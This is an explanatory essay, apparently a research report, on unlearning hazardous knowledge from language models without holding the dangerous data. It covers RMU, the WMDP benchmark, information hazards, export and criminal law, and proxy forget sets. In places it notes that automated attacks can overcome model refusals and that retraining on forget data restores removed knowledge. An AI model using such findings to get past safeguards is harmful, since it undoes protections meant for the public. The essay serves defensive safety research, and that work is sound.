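# Removing dangerous capabilities from AI models without holding the dangerous data

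## What it means to remove a capability from a model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it by running an enormous collection of documents through the program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Whatever the model can later state about chemistry, case law or cooking comes from those weights. A small part of this knowledge could help someone do serious harm, and developers would like to remove that part without affecting the rest. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists explosives, biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks as areas where this would improve safety.

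Removing a capability from a model is difficult because the weights have no index. An administrator can delete a customer from a database by finding the row and erasing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can do the same for a scientific paper on virus design, because training turns each document into changes to numbers that the model also uses for everything else it does. An engineer can either train a new model without the paper, which is very expensive, or alter the existing model and then check what changed.

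Knowledge is information that a model can state or use, such as a fact or a procedure. A capability is something the model can do, such as planning a chemical synthesis, and it may draw on many pieces of knowledge that are each harmless on their own. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model that has lost a specific synthesis pathway may rebuild it from the ordinary chemistry it kept. Removing knowledge is therefore a means to removing a capability, but the capability can survive even when the knowledge is successfully removed.

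### Refusing, suppressing and removing

Developers train most public chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the information stays in the weights, where a cleverly worded prompt may still reach it. Removal has a stronger goal, which *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a model "simply incapable of giving the desired answer".

Suppression falls between refusal and removal. A suppressed model stops producing certain content, with or without a refusal, but still retains the knowledge. Because suppression and removal can look identical from the outside, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks results by level. At the lowest level, the outputs have disappeared under normal prompting. At a higher level, the model's internal representations of the material have weakened. At the highest level, the model behaves like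 one that never trained on the material.

Many methods meant to remove a capability seem to do little more than suppress it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text. In one experiment, researchers put a question about the forgotten material next to an unrelated question, and the model then failed at the unrelated one too. Another group looked at the model's internal activity and found that forgotten material formed a separate cluster, far from material the model had never seen. A model that had truly lost the material should treat the two alike. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten text acts as a trigger that makes the model behave as if it were ignorant. They add that suppression may be good enough for many commercial uses, which is fair, but it is less reassuring when the person asking has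 the motive and time to look for a way around it.

### The unlearning objective

Unlearning, in the broad sense common in the literature, means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. In data filtering, developers leave chosen documents out of the training data so that the model never learns from them.

Most unlearning methods need two collections of examples. The forget set tells the method which knowledge to take out. The retain set holds examples of what should stay, and the method uses them to keep the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, combine the two in a general formula:

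$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]}_{\text{forget loss}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]}_{\text{retain loss}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, which the procedure adjusts to make the whole expression as small as possible. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples in a set. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a continuation. The loss $\ell$ shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the continuation the developer wants. That continuation is the ordinary, correct one, $y$, in the retain term and a replacement, $y_f$, in the forget term, such as "I don't know" or something bland.

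The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the objective gives to preserving general ability relative to removing the target capability. Raising it protects general ability but makes it more likely that the target capability remains. Without a retain set, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing in the formula protects the rest of the model. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still starts from this two-part objective.

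Gradient ascent does not need $y_f$, because it only penalises the model for predicting the forget text well. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, show why this is crude. They wanted a model to forget the Harry Potter novels, which contain sentences such as "Hello. My name is Harry". They observe that penalising the model for predicting "Harry" here mostly makes it unlearn what "my name is" means. Very little of the text in a novel is specific to that novel. They instead estimated, for each word, what a model that had never read the books would have predicted, and trained the model towards that. When the model was prompted with "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next word fell from 22% to zero over 120 training steps, and "the" became the most likely next word.

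Other methods, such as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), act on a model's internal activations rather than its predictions. RMU disrupts the activations that forget data produces. These methods also need a forget set to determine which activations to change.

### Deleting records and removing a domain

Research on machine unlearning began with privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked what that should mean for a model already trained on the data. The early answers were methods for exact deletion. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes one from this period that splits the training data into shards, so that withdrawing one record means retraining only a small part of the system.

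Record deletion has a clear standard of success, which is the model that the same training procedure would have produced without the deleted records. If $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the model that a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from data $D$, and $S$ is the set of records to delete, the standard is $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$. Approximate methods try to produce a model statistically close to this one with less computation than retraining.

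Matching a model retrained without the forget set is the wrong standard for removing dangerous knowledge, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They describe a model that classifies shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still classifies circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. If the original model had memorised none of the deleted examples, perfect record deletion would leave it unchanged. The ideal for removing a domain is instead $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept, whether or not anyone has found it. The forget set is then only a sample of $S^{\text{full}}$, and the method has to generalise from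 it.

That generalisation can fail. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for record deletion worked when researchers had identified all the bad examples but failed "catastrophically" when only some had been identified. With a hazard such as biological weapons, researchers normally have only some of the examples.

Researchers have not settled on names for the two kinds of removal. Triantafillou and colleagues would call record deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing whole concepts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose nearly the reverse, with "unlearning" reserved for deleting a precisely specified set of data and words such as "suppression" or "alignment" used for the rest. They argue that safety removal rests on a policy choice that can't be settled by listing documents, such as whether a model that must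 not help with bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of general chemistry. Both groups agree that a method that achieves one kind of removal may not achieve the other.

### Why a list of books does not define a subject

The Harry Potter experiment illustrates the problem with harmless text. Eldan and Russinovich said they were aiming for record deletion, which meant making the model imitate one trained on everything except the target text. Their forget set contained the novels, about 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), plus a million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The model's score on their own measure of familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007.

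The model retained some knowledge and still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich describe these leaks as "wikipedia-level" knowledge that people can have without reading the books. They suspect that it came from material their forget set did not cover, such as pages about merchandise and the theme park. They also worried that the method might erase the encyclopedia article about the books along with the books. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the same model gave inconsistent answers in later testing. It denied that any series called "Harry Potter" exists and, on another prompt, attributed one of the novels to a "Chris Moriarty".

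Whether the leftover knowledge counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the unlearning. If the purpose was to honour a claim over the text of the novels, it is not a failure for the model to name Hogwarts. Liu and colleagues instead interpret the experiment as an attempt to remove Harry Potter as a subject, in which case the leak matters regardless of its source. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets a different goal. The benchmark puts the novels in the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them in the retain set, so the model should forget what Aunt Petunia says to her son at breakfast but remember the spell for opening things.

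The novels at least form a finite list, but the material on a subject does not. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) separates the real forget set, meaning passages that occur in the training data, from an ideal one that adds every other text carrying the same information. Nobody can write out the ideal set for Harry Potter, let alone for a branch of microbiology. As an example of deleting more broadly, Bogen and colleagues imagine trying to remove Spiderman by deleting everything on comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue. This might work, but it would also remove a great deal of other knowledge.

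### Reading the scores

To check whether a removal worked, researchers usually give the model a multiple-choice test before and after. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a model with no useful knowledge of the subject should score about 25%. The most common test for hazards is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of questions on knowledge closely related to weapons hazards.

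Removing a capability can also remove harmless knowledge, so researchers test for that loss separately. They usually use MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, often alongside school mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K. The figures below come from Zhu and colleagues, who applied RMU to a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the forget set that experts had assembled for WMDP's biology questions.

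| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 67.5% | 30.9% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| MMLU, college biology | 72.9% | 60.4% |
| MMLU, college medicine | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 50.2% | 48.6% |

A rough correction for guessing makes the first row easier to interpret. If the model either knows an answer or picks at random, the share it knows is its accuracy minus 0.25, divided by 0.75. This share falls from about 57% to about 8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, pure guessing scores between roughly 22% and 28% about 95% of the time, so a score of 30.9% on a test of that length would suggest that a little knowledge survived. A score well below 25% would also suggest surviving knowledge, since the model would have to identify the right answers somehow to avoid them so reliably.

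The overall MMLU score fell by less than three points, but college biology fell by more than twelve and college medicine by more than thirteen. The overall score averages dozens of subjects, so it hides large losses in the few that are closely related to the hazard. Those are the subjects that doctors and biologists would want the model to keep.

A score near chance also doesn't show whether a capability was removed or only suppressed. Multiple-choice accuracy measures whether a model can pick out the right answer under one style of questioning, and either change can lower it. Yoon and colleagues criticize WMDP for this reason, arguing that it measures "capability suppression". A score of 25% isn't always the right target either. A model that had never seen any weapons-related text but knew ordinary biology well could probably rule out some wrong options and beat chance, so pushing its score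 down to 25% may mean damaging its knowledge of ordinary biology.

All of this assumes that someone has a forget set. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) says that before any unlearning method can run, someone must identify the knowledge to be removed and represent it as data, and that this choice largely decides what the method will remove. Developers can buy the books if they want to remove a series of novels, but a forget set for a biological weapon could require compiling material that nobody should have in one place. The formula allows other sources of data, however. Liu and colleagues note that forget data need not come from the model's training data, and that developers can extract it from the model or synthesise it from a description of the concept.

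## Why defenders may be unable to hold the dangerous material

Defenders are the people and organizations that try to make a model safer, including the company that trained it, university researchers and government institutes. They may be unable to hold the material they want a model to forget, for at least five reasons. The information could help an attacker if it spread, possessing it may be a crime, a government may have classified it, someone may steal or leak it, and finding and checking it may cost too much. These barriers affect different defenders and have different remedies. For example, a larger budget can pay for more experts to check the material, but it can't make an illegal image lawful to own.

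### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose spread could enable harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011. The danger comes from the content, so the holder's good intentions do not remove it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, faced this problem when they wrote the public test of weapons-related knowledge described above. They asked about related knowledge instead of the most dangerous knowledge itself, because building a dataset of the latter "would increase the attack capabilities of malicious actors". They then asked experts in each field to flag any question that seemed sensitive, and immediately dropped those questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Li and colleagues excluded some areas of biology before this review, because they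 thought a public benchmark should not even list them.

A description of the hazard can therefore be hazardous too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had filtered out biology related to weapons. They gave a language model written criteria for deciding which documents counted as hazardous. Their paper prints the instructions but replaces the criteria with the word "REDACTED". Readers can see that one match was enough to flag a document and that borderline cases counted as hazardous, but they can't see what counted as a match. The redaction protects the public, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging whether the criteria were too broad or too narrow.

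The same appendix shows why the definition covers only true information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting biology papers to contain false statements, and gave the language model a sample passage with its rewritten version. They redacted the original passage but printed the false one, which is about anthrax, in full.

The harm added by publishing information depends on how easily people who might misuse it could find it anyway. Li and colleagues included some laboratory topics with acknowledged risks because they judged that even a low-skilled person could find most of that knowledge through routine online sources. Estimating how easily such people could find something takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree.

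Information hazards also make it harder to find out how dangerous a model is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A firmer answer would presumably require comparing a model's advice with the correct steps, and defenders are reluctant to write those steps down.

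### Export controls, state secrets and criminal law

The law restricts some information regardless of how risky anyone thinks it is. Before releasing WMDP, Li and colleagues had outside lawyers review it against two sets of US export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military equipment and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under both, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even if the data never leaves the United States. This matters for AI research because teams are often international. The WMDP consortium, for example, included researchers at an institute in Hyderabad.

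Both sets of rules largely exempt information that is already public. They would therefore rarely restrict a journal article, but they might restrict an expert's unpublished notes on how to make a published method work. Those notes could also be the most useful part of a forget set.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design and manufacture from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1979 the government used the Act to win a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the journalist, Howard Morland, had worked largely from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A private developer that assembled a good forget set on bomb design could face the same restrictions. It would also struggle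 to check the set's accuracy, because the people who know the answers may not confirm them. Officials with the right clearance can hold the material, which is why one developer has worked with the US government on a classifier for nuclear questions.

Images of child sexual abuse are another hard case, because the law also covers artificial ones. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing such images is already illegal, including when AI generates them. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by generating a synthetic set or using the model's own outputs. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce this material. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

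The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may provide a way around this for testing. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 has allowed the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possession of these images. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. However, the Act does not itself authorise anyone, and the minister does not seem to have made any regulations yet.

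Even with regulations in place, permission to test might not cover removal. The Act defines testing as investigating whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used for that purpose. It extends to activities "in connection with" testing, which leaves some room for interpretation, but it does not mention collecting images to train a model to forget them. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that permission to test includes permission to keep a forget set.

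### Leaks, theft and cost

A defender with legal permission still has to keep the material secure. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the UK government plans to bring together experts to oversee the authorised testing. They will work to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal content from leaking, and support the researchers, whom the work could affect emotionally even if the material stays secure.

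A leaked forget set could harm the public because people could read it or reverse the removal by training the model on it again. O'Brien and colleagues extracted keywords for their filter from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and they also used WMDP's biology documents to attack their own filtered models with further training. They suggest that attackers with enough computing power may find good training data the hardest thing to obtain. If so, a defender who compiles an excellent forget set has also done the hardest part of the attacker's work, and a better set would do more harm if it leaked.

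Researchers respond by limiting access. People have to apply for WMDP's biology forget set. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld the documents that their filters had removed. These measures reduce the number of copies, but anyone who receives a copy can still lose it.

Cost is the most ordinary barrier. WMDP, which contains 3,668 questions, cost more than $200,000 to develop. Much of the effort was expert time, since at least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality, and the questions were also screened for sensitive content. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good collection of training documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They expect a hazardous collection to be harder to build than WMDP's relatively harmless one because the necessary expertise is harder to find. These sums are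 small for a large AI company but could take up most of a university group's budget. The cost also deters some attackers, who would need the same experts.

### The argument that removal is impossible

These barriers suggest a pessimistic argument about dangerous capabilities:

1. Removing a capability from a model requires examples of it.
2. Any examples good enough for the job are dangerous.
3. Defenders cannot hold dangerous examples.
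4. Therefore, defenders cannot remove the capability.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Let $E$ be all the collections of examples that would be good enough to remove the capability, $D$ all the dangerous collections, and $H$ all the collections that a defender can hold. By the first premise, removal needs a collection that belongs to both $E$ and $H$. The other two premises rule this out:

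$$E\subseteq D\quad\text{and}\quad D\cap H=\varnothing\quad\Rightarrow\quad E\cap H=\varnothing$$

Anyone who thinks removal is possible must therefore reject at least one premise. Each of the four substitutes in the following sections amounts to rejecting one.

| Substitute | Premise it denies | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy data: real material close to the hazard | 2 | Removing the nearby knowledge also removes the hazard |
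| Synthetic forget set: text a language model writes from a description | 2 | The text can be relevant enough to work without containing dangerous details |
| Concept-level features: parts of the model that respond to a topic | 1 | Developers can find and alter the right part without hazardous examples |
| Red-team outputs: harmful text drawn from the model | 3 | Defenders can safely and lawfully keep what the model already produces |

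The second premise depends on what "good enough" means, and therefore on how well a removal method generalises from its forget set. Li and colleagues did not allow training on the test questions, because they wanted unlearning methods that could remove a whole area of knowledge using limited samples. Harmless samples from the edge of the area may be enough for a method that generalises well. Otherwise the samples have to come from the dangerous centre, and the premise holds.

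A synthetic forget set lets defenders avoid holding dangerous material only if its text is harmless. If a language model wrote an accurate and detailed account of a weapon for the set, that account would itself be an information hazard.

Concept-level features offer a partial way around the first premise. Researchers usually find a feature by giving the model some text and observing which parts activate. They still need examples, so avoiding dangerous data depends on whether harmless examples can identify the right feature.

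The third premise is the least precise, because "cannot" means something different for each barrier. A university group may be unable to afford material that a large company could buy. A government scientist can lawfully read documents that the company can't. In the UK, permission to hold child abuse images may depend on whether a minister has signed an authorisation. Legal access doesn't always lead defenders to use the material. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on *Deep Ignorance*, but the team still chose to use only existing proxy datasets.

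One argument against the third premise is that a defender who uses red-team outputs already has the model, so saving some of its outputs adds little new danger. This is plausible for text that is easy to get from the model, but less so for text that took testers weeks of skilled work to obtain, because a saved copy would spare an attacker that work.

### What the developer already has

A more direct objection to the third premise is that if a model can describe a dangerous procedure, its developer probably already has documents describing that procedure, or at least its parts, in the training corpus. The developer has stored these documents for months or years without obvious harm, so it seems odd to claim that it cannot hold them.

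This objection to the third premise applies only to defenders who have the corpus. Many people who want to make a model safer have downloaded its weights but have never seen its training data.

For the original developer, the usual reply is that collecting and labelling the documents makes them more dangerous. If a corpus of 300 million documents contained all 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, someone reading the corpus at random would find one about every 12,000 documents, whereas the forget set contains nothing else. The labels also add information that the documents themselves don't contain, because they show which papers an expert considers relevant to weapons. The US government made a similar claim in the *Progressive* case, where the article was restricted although much of its source material was not.

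Comparing the forget set with random reading exaggerates how much it would help an attacker, however, because an attacker would use a search engine or start from the reference list of a review article. For ordinary published papers, the forget set may not be much better than what someone with moderate skill could find in an afternoon. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from papers in PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and most of those papers are presumably easy to find by subject. A few may be harder to recognise as important, and the experts' selection would still help an attacker identify those.

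A crude selection would help a thief even less. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filters removed, and they had deliberately set those filters to remove too much. They printed a few randomly chosen examples of what one filter removed from the data for the final stage of training, including a summary of research on Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers, commonly on medicine, public health and virology. A thief would have obtained something like a large medical library mixed with a lot of unrelated material. Withholding the collection had few drawbacks and may have been sensible, but it seems unlikely to serve as a guide to making a weapon.

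The reply is much stronger when the relevant passages are rare, come from unrelated sources and mean little to a non-expert. If experts added notes on how the passages fit together, or on which published claims are wrong, the set would save an attacker years of learning. It would then contain knowledge that the training corpus lacked, so it would be more than a sorted portion of that corpus.

The original model is another reason to doubt that a forget set adds much to the risk from theft. Until the removal is finished, and afterwards if the developer keeps a backup, the developer's servers also hold this model, which can answer questions about the hazard. A thief who could reach the forget set might be able to take the model as well. The set would still be worth protecting, because it is easier to copy than the weights of a large model and a thief could use it without relying on the model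 to answer correctly.

The Act creates a new offence, not yet in force, of possessing certain pornographic images that appear to involve children under 16. A person has a defence if they had not seen the image and had no reason to suspect what it was. A developer with millions of unexamined images might be able to rely on a defence of this kind, but could not do so after its staff had found and labelled the illegal ones.

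Developers can sometimes avoid creating a collection of hazardous documents by using software that checks each document as it passes and discards the hazardous ones without saving them. The software still needs criteria for deciding what to discard, and O'Brien and colleagues redacted theirs.

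## Related data that is safer to hold

Proxy data is real material that is close to a hazard but that defenders consider safe enough to hold. A developer who uses it hopes that removing the nearby knowledge from a model will also remove the dangerous capability. The main evidence on whether this works comes from WMDP, the public question set described above, and RMU, the removal method that Li and colleagues published with it in 2024.

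### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into green, yellow and red hazard levels. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. Red is the hazard itself, such as instructions for producing smallpox or the ability to attack a power grid. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without seeing its source code). The questions in WMDP cover yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues aim to remove red knowledge by removing yellow knowledge, while keeping as much green knowledge as possible.

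Yellow knowledge can be a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazard. A precursor is an earlier step towards the hazard. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new viruses, so removing knowledge of it from a model should also remove much of the model's ability to help develop new viruses. A neighbour belongs to the same topic as the hazard but is less sensitive. In chemistry, a topic such as synthesis contains both harmless and very dangerous questions, so the experts wrote questions near the boundary. A component is one part of the hazard. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and removing knowledge of these parts makes a model less useful for building one. Many components also have defensive uses, so the experts chose ones that are mainly offensive.

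These relations give different reasons to expect that removing the related data will also remove the hazard. If a weapon needs a component and nothing can replace it, removing knowledge of that component should be enough, though a user could still look it up elsewhere. Removing a precursor helps only if the model has no other route to the hazard, and it may have one, since Barez and colleagues warn that models could rebuild a synthesis from ordinary chemistry. The argument for neighbours is the weakest, because knowing one synthesis doesn't require knowing another. Removing a neighbour works only if the model happens to store the two in a similar way, which researchers have to test.

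### Building the questions and the forget sets

The experts started from threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. The biology threat model covers choosing an agent, then designing, building and testing it. The cybersecurity threat model has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in. The chemistry threat model covers obtaining, making, purifying, transporting and using a substance. For each threat model, the experts wrote four-option multiple-choice questions that an attacker might need to answer.

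The result was 3,668 questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cover the threat models unevenly. About 1,240 of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and turning them into attacks, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest stage, while only 20 concern gathering information. In biology, Li and colleagues added nothing on releasing a pandemic agent beyond what the questions about historical attacks covered. A public proxy therefore has deliberate gaps, including in some of the most dangerous areas.

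Besides screening out sensitive questions that were too close to red, the team removed questions that were too close to green. The first release had 4,157 questions. According to the project's change log, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, later cuts included some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions with "insufficient dual-use potential", which the team dropped in April 2024 after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Harmless questions are a defect in this kind of test because a precise removal method would leave the model able to answer them, and the benchmark would count those correct answers as failures.

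The forget sets came from public sources. The PubMed papers in the biology set are those the experts had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed, usable content about attacks. They kept only passages that scored 9 or 10. This selects the most practical material, so the cybersecurity forget set is probably closer to red than the word "proxy" suggests.

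SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that handles requests for the biology set, asks applicants to list their institutions and everyone who may have access, and to agree not to share it without permission. These conditions are lighter than those the law sets for classified documents, but they show that the set's owners do not consider even the proxy entirely safe.

### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when the text is hazardous and its usual activations when the text is ordinary. This requires two copies of the model, one to train and a frozen one for comparison.

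The procedure starts with a choice of layer, $\ell$, and a random vector $\mathbf{u}$. This vector has as many entries as the layer has activations. RMU draws each entry at random between 0 and 1, scales the whole vector to a length of one, and keeps it fixed from then on. The forget loss then measures how far the model's activations on hazardous text are from a multiple of this vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

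Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_f$, $L_f$ is its number of tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ in the copy that RMU is changing. $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The loss would be zero if every token in every hazardous passage produced the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The layer would then pass on no information about what the passage said.

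The target's direction doesn't seem to matter. An earlier version of the method steered activations along a chosen concept vector, but Li and colleagues found that the gain came from making the activations larger, which makes them hard for later layers to process. A random direction worked as well. Unlike the Harry Potter method, RMU therefore doesn't need a replacement answer or a description of what an ignorant model would write.

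The retain loss compares the changed copy with the frozen one on ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\big\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

RMU adds the two and adjusts the weights to reduce the total:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The number $\alpha$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$ in the general formula given earlier. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1,200 and $c$ to 6.5. For the larger Yi-34B, they set $\alpha$ to 350 and $c$ to 300. They found these values by trial and error, and a developer with a different model would have to search for new ones.

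RMU changes only a small part of the model. It calculates both losses at layer $\ell$, the seventh layer in Zephyr-7B, and adjusts weights only in that layer and the two before it. Within those layers, it changes only the blocks that Li and colleagues believe hold most of the model's knowledge. It makes at most 500 updates. To remove both biology and cybersecurity, it alternates between them from one update to the next.

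The forget set therefore only identifies which activations to disrupt. A hazardous topic missing from the forget set will be affected only if text about it produces activations similar to those from the forget papers. A proxy could work this way, but harmless subjects are also at risk because text about them may produce similar activations.

### What RMU removed, and what later methods add

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three openly available models. Each cell shows accuracy before and after removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The last two columns are MMLU subjects close to the hazards.

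| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2% | 44.0 → 28.2% | 45.8 → 45.8% | 58.1 → 57.1% | 52.4 → 25.9% | 65.0 → 45.0% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7% | 49.7 → 29.0% | 58.6 → 55.4% | 72.6 → 70.6% | 57.2 → 22.3% | 84.0 → 46.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0% | 52.0 → 30.8% | 55.2 → 54.7% | 68.2 → 67.1% | 50.0 → 34.3% | 80.0 → 58.0% |

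This was a large improvement in 2024. Of three older methods, the one that lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score the most left it at 43.8% and cut the model's MMLU score to 51.2%. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack that overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps got only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500 steps, although the team tried just one question per subject. But further training on the forget data restored the cybersecurity knowledge.

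Removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged and lowered the other two models' chemistry scores by at most about three points. The removal does not make a model generally worse at answering questions about weapons, so each hazard needs its own proxy.

Later methods have pushed biology scores down to chance, but the loss of other knowledge varies. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on Zephyr-7B, all of which lowered the biology score from 64.6% to between 25% and 28%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 49.4% with RMU and to 52.6% with the paper's own method, which also teaches the model to refuse questions about the removed knowledge. RMU's drop of about nine points on MMLU was larger than the one point its inventors reported, probably in part because the later comparison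 pushed the biology score lower. *OFMU* (2025) reports smaller differences between methods. Its method beat RMU by 1.5 points on biology, 2.1 on cybersecurity and 0.4 on MMLU.

Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and redirect activations while the model is running. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point, a better tradeoff than RMU's on the same model. However, the method only suppresses the knowledge, which stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could switch the suppression off. It also still relies on WMDP's forget set to find the activations.

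Zephyr-7B is also a weak model by current standards. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four more recent open models score between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions and between 65% and 77% on chemistry. RMU can work on newer models, but unevenly. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) used RMU to lower Qwen2.5-14B's biology score from 79.2% to 22.9%, while an average of its scores on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 72.7%. On Llama 3.1-8B, RMU lowered the biology score only to 37.0%, and the same average fell by 20 points.

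### The 122 withheld questions

All of these scores measure yellow knowledge, but a proxy is meant to remove red knowledge. The most direct test of whether it does uses questions that nobody outside the project can see. While screening WMDP, the experts removed 122 biology questions because they contained sensitive information, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test of especially hazardous knowledge.

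Li and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B both the private and the public questions, before and after RMU. Its accuracy on the public set fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the private set was similar both times. They conclude that WMDP is "a reasonable proxy" for especially hazardous knowledge. In their summary for the Center for AI Safety, they make the stronger claim that unlearning the public information "successfully removes" knowledge of the private questions.

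The result does rule out one bad outcome, in which RMU removed only the knowledge that was safe enough to publish and left the related sensitive facts intact. In that case, the private score would have stayed high while the public score fell. Before removal, Zephyr-7B knew the sensitive answers about as well as the others, so the experts' safety-based separation of the questions did not match a difference in what the model knew.

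The result is much weaker as evidence about proxies in general. The test compares two versions of one model, in one subject and with one removal method, so it can't show how closely the two scores would follow each other across models or with a method that removes knowledge differently. Biology may also be unusually favourable, because Li and colleagues regard it as the area with the most knowledge that is purely offensive.

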